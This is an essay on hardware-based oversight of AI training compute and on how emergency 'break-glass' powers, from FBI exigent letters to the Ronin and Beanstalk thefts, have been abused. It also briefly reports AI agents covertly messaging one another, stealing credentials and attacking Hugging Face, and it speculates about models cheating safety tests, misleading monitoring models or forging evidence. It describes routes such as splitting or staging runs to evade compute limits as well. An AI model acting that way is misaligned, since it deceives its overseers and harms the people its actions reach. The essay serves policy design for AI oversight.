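Checking that a developer has described its work truthfully doesn't show that the work is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust. Ideally, the data centre would report only whether the declaration was correct, so a dangerous run would pass if its developer had described it accurately.

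### A dangerous run below the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 operations, and a developer discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computation. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations now takes 5 × 10^25, half the permitted amount. The developer trains it on 25,000 H100s, divided equally among five sites, in about eleven weeks. The model turns out to be very good at something dangerous that no existing test measures.

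The overseer receives signed statements that the run is below the ceiling, that the chips are in permitted countries and that the model has passed its tests. All of them are true, and none gives the overseer a reason to stop the run.

Spreading a run over several sites can hide its size from an overseer who counts each site separately. If a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the limit, were split equally among five sites, each would do only 4 × 10^25. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count the whole run. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of every chip that contributed to its data, with the number of operations each chip has done. It sends this list with any data it passes on. The receiving processor adds new chips to its own list and keeps the higher figure for any chip already listed.

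For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips only added up running totals, A would count its own 2,000 twice and get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so A gets the correct total of 3,000.

A developer could still disguise the results of one run as ordinary data for the next. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or make the developer wait about three months before using it. They calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 in stages would then take at least 30 months. But a developer could also train several models separately and combine them into one system, and the chips could not easily detect this. Splitting the system into smaller models would probably make it less capable.

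Counting computation doesn't help if the danger needs little of it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that people can remove a finished model's safeguards with far less computation than any legal threshold. He cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

The overseer might notice a new method indirectly. Guarantee processors could record power use, memory use and the pattern of communication between chips, and software could flag anything unusual. But developers try new methods all the time. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 80 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of harmless ones. It would flag about 62 harmless runs for each dangerous one it caught, so fewer than 2 per cent of the runs it flagged would be dangerous.

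These records would be more useful after the first incident. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved software on old logs, which could show who else had used the dangerous method. The records probably wouldn't have helped much with the OpenAI agents' message board, because the warning sign was what the agents wrote to one another.

### Informing the key-holders

To judge one of these alarms, the key-holders would need to know what was new about the method and what the model had done. But the method might be the developer's most valuable secret, and records of a model in use may contain its users' private conversations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the information at stake in some possible futures to the location of nuclear weapons. If some key-holders come from rival companies or countries, explaining a dangerous method to them could spread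 it.

The key-holders might also doubt the reports they receive. If a government reported that a model had tried to cheat in its safety tests, its rivals might suspect a trick to slow them down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that signed records could make such a report credible. The records would show that the evidence was genuine, though perhaps not that it was complete.

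One remedy is staged disclosure, in which the overseer normally sees very little but can see more when there is a reason. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could store detailed logs that nobody reads unless there is an incident, as with an aircraft's black box. Another option is to give regulators the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a supervised inspection, in which the overseer's representative studies the records in a controlled setting and takes away only what they can remember.

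A delay long enough to protect a trade secret would be far too long for a 76-hour deadline. Sealed logs could work in an emergency, depending on what counts as an incident that allows investigators to open them. If only an attack on outsiders counted, OpenAI's logs would have stayed sealed until 11 July. If an internal security alert were enough, investigators could have opened them on 27 June, two weeks earlier. But the looser rule would make it easier for a captured overseer to read a rival's logs on a pretext. Outsiders might try this too, since criminals have already sent technology companies false emergency requests for people's data.

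Petrie and Aarne also suggest having a language model read the logs on site and report only its conclusions. It could work quickly and might detect things that no fixed rule covers. But the key-holders would have to trust it, and a capable model under investigation might be able to mislead it.

People could inspect the records within hours only if they had prepared beforehand. A standing panel could obtain security clearance and learn what each developer's ordinary runs look like. In an emergency, it would study the records and advise the key-holders without disclosing the secrets.

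But if all the key-holders relied on the panel, their votes would no longer be independent. Under the earlier assumptions, seven key-holders who study the evidence separately and need four votes approve 99.7 per cent of necessary stops and 3.3 per cent of unnecessary ones. If all seven instead follow the majority of a three-person panel, whose members are each as reliable as one key-holder, they approve 97.2 per cent of necessary stops and 10.4 per cent of unnecessary ones. The panel would also be easier to capture. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, the chance of capturing at least two of the three panel members, enough to steer the decision, is 2.8 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent for at least four of the seven key-holders.

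A developer's staff can already see the details. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists rewards for whistleblowers among the measures that could supplement the hardware. An employee could tell the panel which of thousands of logs to open, and the panel could then use the signed logs to confirm or refute the employee's report. Checking the logs would also offer some protection against employees who invent a danger for a reward or a competitor's bribe.

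Staff can still misjudge what they see, as OpenAI's staff did with the message board on 27 June. A reporting rule should therefore cover unusual facts, such as agents leaving one another messages, whether or not staff consider them dangerous.

### Is a power to pause enough?

A general power to pause might seem to avoid most of these difficulties. The power is narrow, but it covers unforeseen dangers because nobody has to describe the danger in a rule first. The overseer may not even need to recognise the danger, since a warning from a victim could be enough to justify a pause. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July attack without any access to OpenAI's records.

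But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it. An overseer with the same information would have had to pause every developer that might be responsible, or wait until somebody traced the agents. A victim's warning also comes only after the harm has begun, and in the example of the run below the ceiling, there might be no victim until someone used the finished model. Even if the overseer could only pause runs, it could use that power against anyone. Without access to the details, it would struggle to show that it had stopped a competitor's run for a good reason.

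A pause power is therefore enough to halt a danger that depends on known chips, but recognising a new danger in time will often take much broader access to records. The same people don't need both the power and the access, since a panel could be allowed only to read the records while separate key-holders could only stop a run.

The pause could also come before the inspection. Under the staged rule, two key-holders could halt a run for 72 hours on limited evidence. The panel would examine the logs during the pause, and the key-holders would use its findings to decide whether to extend it. This order requires much less disclosure at the start, when there is least time for it.

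Acting on limited evidence would lead to more unnecessary stops, though. If each key-holder approved 40 per cent of unnecessary stops instead of 20 per cent, the chance that at least two of the seven would approve any given one would rise from 42 to 84 per cent. For 100 false alarms, the cost of pausing would double to about $250 million. Giving some key-holders clearance to see the details beforehand could reduce that cost, but only if enough of them had it. If just two were cleared and both had to agree, the overseer could reach both within an hour only 64 per cent of the time. With four cleared, it could reach at least two in that time 97 per cent of the time.

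## How have break-glass provisions been abused?

A rule that lets two key-holders pause a training run for 72 hours is a break-glass provision, because it lets them skip the five-key approval that a longer stop needs. So far, the only estimate of how often they might abuse it assumes that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being captured. In other fields, recorded misuse of emergency exceptions involves thieves and a government that stretched its powers, but also many ordinary employees who were busy, copied a bad habit from colleagues or forgot to cancel something.

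Break-glass provisions failed in six ways. Officials claimed emergencies that didn't exist, staff used an exception in their daily work, and criminals posed as the police. A temporary permission stayed in force after the reason for it had ended, a thief borrowed enough votes to pass an emergency measure, and a government kept renewing a 90-day order.

### False claims of emergency

American telephone companies may not normally give customers' records to the government. In the early 2000s, the FBI had two lawful ways to get them in a terrorism investigation without a subpoena. It could issue a national security letter, which the company had to obey. FBI policy required four people to approve each letter: the agent's supervisor, an assistant special agent in charge, the field office's chief lawyer and the special agent in charge, who signed it. The other way was the break-glass provision, which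 let a company volunteer the records if it reasonably believed that somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FBI agents in New York began sending companies "exigent letters", which the law didn't provide for. The letters asked for records immediately because of "exigent circumstances" and promised that a subpoena would follow. They went out with one signature in place of four approvals. A unit at FBI headquarters took up the practice in March 2003. The Justice Department's inspector general told Congress that the unit had issued at least 722 of these letters by November 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers (Fine, 2010, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*). Many of the letters involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena.

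The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (March 2007) made the letters public. It counted 739 letters and about 3,000 numbers. The lower figures come from a fuller investigation that took the Office almost three more years.

The fuller investigation also found that the FBI had often obtained records without even an exigent letter. Staff got information on at least 3,500 phone numbers by asking in person, by telephone or email, or on sticky notes. Employees of three telephone companies worked in the unit's office and could search their companies' databases there, and some let agents read the records on their screens. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to having a cash machine in the living room. Company employees sometimes wrote the exigent letters themselves for the FBI to sign, and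 one had put an icon on his computer desktop to produce them faster.

Investigators interviewed 31 of the 32 people who had signed the letters. Among other excuses, the signers said that they thought somebody else had approved the letters, that they had inherited the practice, and that the companies accepted it. They also disagreed about what "exigent" meant. Some agents and analysts mentioned threats to life, but others described anything important or fast-moving, or anything a senior official demanded. The law relied on the companies to judge whether there was an emergency, but the companies' employees usually heard nothing about the circumstances and assumed the request was urgent.

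Some requests did concern serious terrorist threats. FBI staff told a company's representative that one such case "could be the next 9/11". In another operation, the FBI obtained records on more than 400 phone numbers, although the head of the unit running it didn't think the requests were urgent. Staff also used an exigent letter to get reporters' phone records while looking for the source of a leak. Those records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

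The FBI's own lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and didn't stop them. In 2006, after the inspector general started asking questions, officials issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the FBI already had, without saying so in any of them. The law doesn't allow retroactive approval.

The FBI ended the practice after the 2007 review. It trained its staff, moved the companies' employees out of its offices and required senior officials to approve emergency requests in writing. It also purged the records for nearly 20 per cent of the numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. One company had itself required FBI staff to endorse a statement repeating the legal test for an emergency before it would release any records. Reason (2014) reported that a later inspection found significant improvement, though some problems remained.

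### Routine use

Hospitals give staff access to patient records according to their roles, but Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules. Many hospitals therefore let staff override them.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose records system depended heavily on such overrides. It found that staff used the overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. It doesn't suggest that most of the staff were snooping. A doctor covering for a colleague on another ward, for example, may have to override the rules all day to do her job.

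Frequent overrides still make snooping harder to find. Suppose a hospital's staff override the rules 1,000 times a day and each case takes five minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. If the hospital instead checked a random 2 per cent, and one override in 1,000 was improper, a reviewer would see an improper one about every 50 days and would have to recognise it among roughly 1,000 legitimate ones.

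The hospital had a log, which let Rostad and Edsberg discover the problem without a scandal. The FBI unit neither tracked its exigent letters nor kept copies, so it had to ask the telephone companies which requests still lacked legal paperwork.

### Impersonation

When police believe someone's life is in danger, they can send a technology company an emergency data request, which asks for a customer's details at once. The company then skips some of its usual checks on whether the request is genuine.

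In 2006 Congress made it easier for companies to release telephone records in an emergency. Previously, a company had to reasonably believe that the danger was immediate. After the change, it only had to believe in good faith that someone was in danger and that the information couldn't wait. When Congress relaxed a similar provision in 2002, companies had complained that the stricter test was too hard to meet and might make them withhold information in real emergencies. But the looser test may also make it easier for someone impersonating the police to get records.

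In March 2022, the cybersecurity news site Krebs on Security described how criminals break into police and government email accounts and use them to send emergency data requests. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies, warned that the practice was growing. The FBI had seen someone on a criminal forum offering to sell government email accounts, along with real stolen subpoenas and advice on how to use them. Another person claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries, and lessons in making the fraudulent requests cost $100.

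Forgers invent emergencies to make their requests hard to refuse. In December 2023, criminals were telling companies that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company handed over the information. Another criminal sent PayPal a forged international legal request about child trafficking that included a case number and a legal code for verification, but PayPal refused it.

The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the laws cited belong to the country making the request. If they are still suspicious, they should contact the sender. They would need to use a telephone number they found themselves, since a reply to a hacked email account might go straight to the criminal. Each check takes time, and if the request is genuine, the delay could lead to someone's death.

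### A permission that nobody withdrew

Ronin is a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum over a "bridge", and every withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine.

Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how Sky Mavis obtained a fifth signature. In November 2021, so many people were using the network that Sky Mavis asked for help from the Axie DAO, an organisation that was associated with the game and ran another validator. The Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission.

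On 23 March 2022, thieves who had compromised a Sky Mavis employee got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators. They used the old permission to get the fifth signature. In two transactions they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin. Together these were worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

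Sky Mavis didn't notice for six days, because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It found out when a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

The earlier arithmetic can separate the effect of the forgotten permission from the effect of concentrating keys in one company. Suppose that thieves have a 10 per cent chance of taking over each separate key-holder.

| Who controls the nine signatures | Chance that thieves obtain five |
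|---|---|
| Nine separate holders | 0.09% |
| One company controls four, five others control one each | 4.1% |
| The company can also sign for one of the others | 10% |

Giving one company, Sky Mavis, four keys made a theft about 46 times more likely. The forgotten permission made it about a further 2.4 times more likely, because thieves who broke into Sky Mavis no longer needed to break in anywhere else.

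After discovering the theft, Sky Mavis raised the requirement from five to eight of nine signatures, so any two validators could block a withdrawal. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the company had originally chosen five to avoid delays, because some validators lagged behind the network or got stuck. The company then set out to recruit more validators, aiming for 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. It also planned to require human involvement in withdrawals as large as the stolen ones.

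### A borrowed supermajority

Beanstalk was a service on Ethereum that issued a stablecoin. Its users voted on changes to the software, with votes weighted by how much they held of a token called Stalk. A change normally had to wait seven days, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*, an entry in an online database of attacks. But a two-thirds majority could put an emergency change into effect after 24 hours, according to Halborn, a security firm. Compound, which had no such exception, lost tokens for days while it waited to put a repair into effect.

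In April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk, one to transfer its funds to the attacker and one to donate money to Ukraine. The attacker waited 24 hours and then took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion. A flash loan requires no security because the network cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The attacker used the money to acquire two-thirds of the votes, passed the transfer as an emergency measure, took the funds and repaid the loan.

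Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that the attacker held a supermajority for a single transaction. The software followed its own rules throughout. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* estimates that the service lost about $182 million in total, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

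Beanstalk's designers had assumed that if two-thirds of users wanted to skip the normal wait, there was probably an emergency. But the software counted votes only at the moment of decision, without checking how long anyone had held them, and nobody had to confirm that there was an emergency. The proposals were on a public blockchain, and the 24-hour wait gave users time to inspect them, but nobody stopped the proposals.

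Beanstalk's leaders accepted that the attacker got in because the project lacked protection against flash loans, The Paypers reported. The security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk's code but maintained that the attacker exploited a different version. The developers disputed that account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

The development team learned of the attack immediately, shut down voting and paused the service, but the money was already gone. These steps required a second emergency power, which the team apparently used without a vote.

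### Serial renewal

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Energy Department order a power plant to run during an emergency, without notice or a hearing. In 2015, Congress limited orders that conflict with environmental law to 90 days, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank that opposes the department's recent orders. But the department can renew an order for another 90 days as often as it considers necessary.

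National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 emergency orders by the Department of Energy between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short crises such as hurricanes and extreme cold. In the last two years there have been 61, about 70 times the earlier rate. Some have kept open seven power plants that their owners had planned to retire.

One of the seven is J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan that was due to close on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, the department ordered it to stay available. Michigan's attorney general, Nessel (2025), challenged the second order, issued on 20 August. Nessel (2026) also challenged the fourth, issued on 17 February 2026. The department issued a fifth on 19 May, and Nessel (2026) filed a 94-page objection. Each order had a 90-day sunset, but the plant had been running under them for a year.

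The Department of Energy argues that the emergency was real and continuing. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) maintains that parts of the Midwest were short of both electricity and power plants, and that Campbell was needed to make up the difference. The department had pointed to possible shortfalls in the summer of 2025, and later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. It also cited growing demand from data centres, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency’*. A government lawyer told the appeals court in May 2026 that "substantial evidence" supported the first order, Utility Dive reported.

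The argument has some merit, because an operator can't easily bring back a plant after dismantling it, and a government that waited for blackouts might be too late. The court accepted that an emergency can be foreseeable. If a deteriorating nuclear plant would probably fail in three years unless someone acted now, the department might be entitled to step in, provided it had reason to think the state wouldn't.

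But the court found nothing like that at Campbell, and on 11 September 2026 it ruled against the department by three votes to none (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges described section 202(c) as a last resort for risks that need an immediate federal response. The regional grid operator had already bought enough capacity for the summer of 2025, and the department had given no details of how bad a shortfall might be, or when or where it might happen. The court said that risks five years away were a matter for ordinary planning by states and grid operators. It warned that the department's broad reading would invite "frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

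The ruling came 476 days after the first order and more than a year after that order expired. By then, keeping the plant open had cost $259 million, which its owner wants to recover from customers in Michigan and ten other states. The owner had little reason to resist, because the law protects companies that comply with an order, even if a court later overturns it.

The ruling also did not close the plant immediately. Courts had put several similar lawsuits on hold until this one was decided. In November, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Benesch, advised power companies to watch how the department would respond. It estimated that the decision could expose more than 40 other orders and extensions to legal challenge.

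### How common is abuse?

Calculating an abuse rate requires knowing how many times an exception was used and how many of those uses were improper. Most of these cases provide only one of these numbers or neither.

| Exception | Known uses | Known improper uses |
|---|---|---|
| FBI exigent letters | At least 722 | All bypassed the required approvals; the number without a real emergency is unknown |
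| Hospital overrides | The hospital logged them | Unknown |
| Emergency data requests | No total | Examples only |
| Ronin's leftover permission | Unknown | One theft |
| Beanstalk's emergency vote | Unknown | One theft |
| Section 202(c) orders | 61 in two years | One that a court has overturned; more than 40 similar |

The FBI purged the records for nearly 20 per cent of the numbers when it decided which improperly obtained records it could keep. That figure isn't the share of false emergencies, because an agent might have had a sound reason to want a record without needing it urgently. The unit documented so little that neither the FBI nor the inspector general could later work out how many requests had met the legal test.

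The energy orders come closest to providing a rate of abuse. The share of the 61 orders that were improper ranges from under 2 per cent, if the court's reasoning applies only to the one it overturned, to about two-thirds, if it applies to 40 of them. The older orders are encouraging, since the department used the same power for 47 years in response to short-lived crises. For part of that time, the wording allowed unlimited renewals without causing much trouble. The change in 2025 was in the policy of the people in charge, after a president who had declared a national energy emergency told the department to use the power more.

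Scandals could make abuse look more or less common than it is. Emergency requests that save lives don't lead to congressional hearings, but a successful forgery may never come to light, and the public didn't learn of the exigent letters for four years. These cases therefore can't confirm or refute the assumption that each key-holder has a 10 per cent chance of being captured. They do suggest that the chance changes over time and can change for many people at once.

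For some powers the rate hardly matters. One use of a forgotten permission emptied most of Ronin's bridge, and one emergency vote emptied Beanstalk.

### Which failures could recur in compute oversight?

An overseer might have one emergency power to read a developer's records and another to stop its chips. The power to read is easier to abuse unnoticed, because a developer might not find out that somebody had opened its sealed logs, but would know immediately if its chips stopped, and would complain. People whose telephone records the FBI took would normally have had no way of knowing.

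The FBI's experience is most relevant to a panel that inspects developers' logs. To work quickly, the panel would have to know the developers' systems and staff well. Similar familiarity helped the telephone companies' employees work quickly, but they ended up writing the FBI's requests for it. A developer would have more reason to object than the telephone companies did, because it would be protecting its own secrets rather than handing over other people's. But the logs may also contain private conversations of users, who wouldn't be there to object.

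Hospitals have emergencies every day and thousands of staff who may need to respond. A compute overseer would have far fewer of both, so it should need overrides much less often. A two-key pause could still become routine. On the earlier assumptions, there are 100 false alarms for every real emergency, and the officials pause training in 42 of the false alarms, so only about one pause in 43 would be necessary. If two captured key-holders halted a rival's run on a pretext, their pause would look much like the 42 honest mistakes.

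Digital signatures would defeat the simplest kind of impersonation, because a criminal with a stolen police email account can't sign a stop command. But he could send the key-holders false evidence of a danger to get them to sign the command themselves. The first pause would rest on limited evidence, so a convincing forgery might be enough. He could also steal the keys, as the thieves did at Ronin. An AI system under investigation might try either method, and OpenAI's agents already stole credentials in July 2026.

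Permissions could be forgotten almost anywhere. During a long incident, a key-holder who has to travel might let a colleague sign for her, and both might forget to cancel the arrangement. Under a five-of-seven rule, the colleague would then control two keys. On the usual assumptions, the chance that captured holders could force a stop would rise about fivefold, from 0.018 to 0.09 per cent. That is still small, but the public record would continue to list seven independent holders.

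Renewing a pause repeatedly would be especially effective against a training run. If a court took 476 days to rule on the first pause, its decision would come long after a 100-day run should have finished. By then the developer might have lost its lead, and the overseer might have issued a later order that had to be challenged separately. Limiting each key holder to one short pause every 30 days would restrain two captured holders, but not a government that controlled five keys or could issue the orders alone.

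The Campbell orders also kept a plant running that its owner meant to shut down. A government could use an emergency exception in compute oversight in a similar way, by declaring that national security required a favoured developer's run to continue and exempting it from a ceiling or a pause. This could allow a run to continue when it should have been stopped, whereas the other kinds of abuse described here would mainly lead to wrongful stops or stolen information.

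Beanstalk's failure is the one most specific to its setting, because anyone could buy voting power there or borrow it for a few seconds. Named key-holders can be bribed or threatened, but nobody can borrow control of five of them for a single transaction. A government that can appoint acting key-holders might come close by replacing several overnight and restoring the originals after the vote.

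## Which safeguards make an emergency power harder to abuse without making it slow?

A safeguard slows an emergency response only if somebody has to satisfy it before acting. FBI agents needed four approvals to send a national security letter, which gave them a reason to send exigent letters instead. An automatic log, or an investigation the following month, does not delay the initial response.

### Before, during and after an emergency

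| Safeguard | When it applies | Does it delay the first action? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of an emergency | Before | Slightly, while someone checks that the situation fits |
| Drills and named deputies | Before | No, they usually speed it up |
| Approval by other people | Before | Yes |
| Limits on what the first action can do | During | Only if the danger calls for something more |
| Automatic record | During | No |
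| Notice to whoever is affected | During | Only if it must come first |
| Sunset | Afterwards | No |
| Independent review | Afterwards | No |
| Compensation for a wrongful stop | Afterwards | Not directly, but an overseer with little money may hesitate |
| Penalties for misuse | Afterwards | Not directly, but officials who fear them may hesitate |

Appointing deputies for key-holders reduces delay but can make capture easier. If each of the seven key-holders names a deputy who can also be reached within an hour with probability 0.8, the chance of assembling five keys in that time rises from 85.2 to 99.8 per cent. But 14 people then have access to the seven keys. If deputies could sign at any time, the chance that captured people could gather five keys would rise about 21-fold, to 0.37 per cent. If a deputy's key worked only after the holder had failed to answer for 15 minutes, the chance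 would be about 0.04 per cent, provided captured deputies couldn't choose a moment when the holders were away.

Penalties can delay officials even when the written procedure is fast. On the earlier assumptions, only about one short pause in 43 is necessary. An official who was fined for each of the other 42 would soon stop ordering pauses. It would be safer to punish dishonesty, such as inventing evidence, but not honest mistakes. An automatic record of what the official knew at the time would help investigators tell the two apart.

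### Surveillance first, court approval later

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs electronic surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. Normally the government must get approval from a judge on a special court before it starts. In an emergency, the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, may authorise the surveillance before a judge approves it.

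The Attorney General must reasonably determine that the surveillance can't wait for a court order and that the facts would justify one. According to the text on CustomsMobile, he or she must also tell a judge about the decision at the time and apply for an order within seven days.

If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop. The government can't use what it collected as evidence in court or before any other official body. Officials can't use or disclose what they learned about an American citizen or permanent resident without that person's consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The court normally notifies an American target, though a judge can postpone the notice or, for good reason, waive it.

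These consequences make a false emergency less attractive to the government, because it risks losing what it gained. The same idea could work for an overseer's power to read a developer's sealed logs. If a court refused approval, the overseer would have to delete its copies and could not use them against the developer, although its investigators would still remember any trade secrets they had read. The idea works less well for a power to stop chips, because a court can't give a developer back its lost days and would have to award money instead.

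Congress has lengthened the deadline twice, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in December 2001 and seven days in 2008. The longer deadlines gave officials more time to write their applications, but also let them listen for longer without a judge's approval. A seven-day deadline would be useless for a 72-hour pause, since the run could resume before the court heard about it. The overseer might instead have to apply within 24 hours.

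Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate in 2003 that he had approved more than 170 emergency authorisations in 2002, over three times the total for the previous 23 years. The attacks of September 2001 presumably explain much of that rise. His figures don't include how many of the applications the court later refused, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of abuse.

Acting before a court approves can still be slow. After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised some surveillance outside FISA. When the press revealed this in December 2005, Ashcroft's successor, Alberto Gonzales, defended it partly by arguing that the emergency clause took too long to use. Intelligence officers and lawyers first had to satisfy him that the case would meet the full legal standard. His critics had reason to doubt an argument for bypassing the court entirely. But if he was right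 about the paperwork, most of the delay came from the amount of evidence required at the start. The two-key pause avoids that delay because only an extension needs a full case.

The later review also has to be good enough to catch a weak case. The surveillance court usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications for surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four. Those were ordinary applications, but a judge reviewing an emergency one depends on the government's account in the same way. A court reviewing a pause could hear both sides, because the developer would already know that its chips had been stopped.

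### Ackerman's rising majorities

A court can reject a false claim of emergency, but a state of emergency that was justified at first may still last too long. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes a way to end emergencies that politicians would rather keep. Ackerman feared that a frightened public would accept permanent new restrictions after each terrorist attack, and he wanted to allow strong but temporary measures instead.

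Under his plan, the executive acts alone for a week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting. After that, each renewal needs more votes.

| Period | Approval needed | Members of a 100-seat chamber who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First one or two weeks | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 21 |

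Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator" requires a larger legislative majority each time an emergency power is renewed. It doesn't delay the first action. A legislator can vote for the emergency while people are afraid, then vote against a later renewal without seeming indifferent to the danger. Because the executive will soon need the opposition's votes, it has a reason to use its powers with restraint.

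The government also has a reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to every document. The committees would decide how much to publish. When the emergency ends, an inquiry led by the opposition would have to report publicly within a year. The agency responsible for detaining innocent people would compensate them from its own budget, making it expensive to hold people without checking their cases.

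South Africa already had a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, both by simple majority. Further extensions need 60 per cent. Ackerman welcomes this but notes that the governing party then held 266 of 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely on its own.

Other lawyers objected to the plan in the same journal a few months later. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, focuses on preventive detention. Ackerman would let the government hold suspects for 45 to 60 days without the usual evidence, and he accepts that most people caught in a mass arrest may be innocent. Cole objects that a large vote doesn't make it right to lock up someone who has done nothing, and that compensation comes only afterwards. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject the idea of setting the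 Constitution aside in emergencies.

Their objections matter less for compute, since a paused training run isn't a person in a cell. Two other difficulties matter more.

One safeguard is a strict condition for triggering the power. Ackerman would allow emergency powers only after an actual attack. He argues that security services can always describe some threat and the public can't check secret reports, whereas nobody can fake an event like the attacks of September 2001. Under that rule, an overseer couldn't have acted against OpenAI's agents until they attacked Hugging Face. If a model's first harm were irreversible, the overseer would act too late. Compute oversight therefore needs a trigger that covers warnings, which requires stronger checks against false ones.

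The other difficulty is that some dangers last. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution for allowing only one extension, after which the emergency ends even if the danger continues. But he expects his own 80 per cent requirement to end almost any emergency unless terrorists keep attacking. The table shows a similar escalator for the seven key-holders, under the earlier assumptions.

| Vote to extend a stop | Keys needed | Necessary extension approved | Unnecessary extension approved | Captured holders can block it |
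|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 99.7% | 3.3% | 0.27% |
| Second | 5 | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Third | 6 | 85.0% | 0.04% | 15% |

A necessary stop would survive all three votes about 83 per cent of the time if the officials judged it afresh each time. That may be too low for a dangerous model whose developer can wait for the stop to lapse. A terrorist emergency tends to fade as investigators find the culprits, but a dangerous model remains dangerous until someone repairs or deletes it. An escalator suits the period when nobody yet knows whether a run is dangerous. Once a court or panel has established that it is, an ordinary legal ban would make more sense than an emergency stop renewed every few weeks.

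The intervals would also need to be much shorter than those in Ackerman's proposal. Under his proposal, a simple majority could keep an emergency going for up to three months, which is most of a 100-day training run.

### How the National Emergencies Act lost its check

Ackerman hoped to replace the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee had set out to study an emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, and found three others still in force. It also found about 470 provisions that gave presidents extra powers in emergencies.

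The Act ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president can still declare an emergency alone and without delay, but must publish the declaration. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to meet and consider a vote on ending it. As first written, the Act let simple majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's agreement.

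The Supreme Court removed that last check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The case concerned one man's deportation, but the reasoning applied to every law that let Congress overrule the executive without sending the president a bill to sign or veto. In 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Diamond calls this threshold effectively insurmountable in *One Emergency After Another* (2026).

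A president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, enough to sustain a veto, even if all the other senators and the entire House want to end it. At the top of Ackerman's escalator, where renewal requires an 80 percent vote, 21 senators could end the same emergency even if everyone else wanted to keep it.

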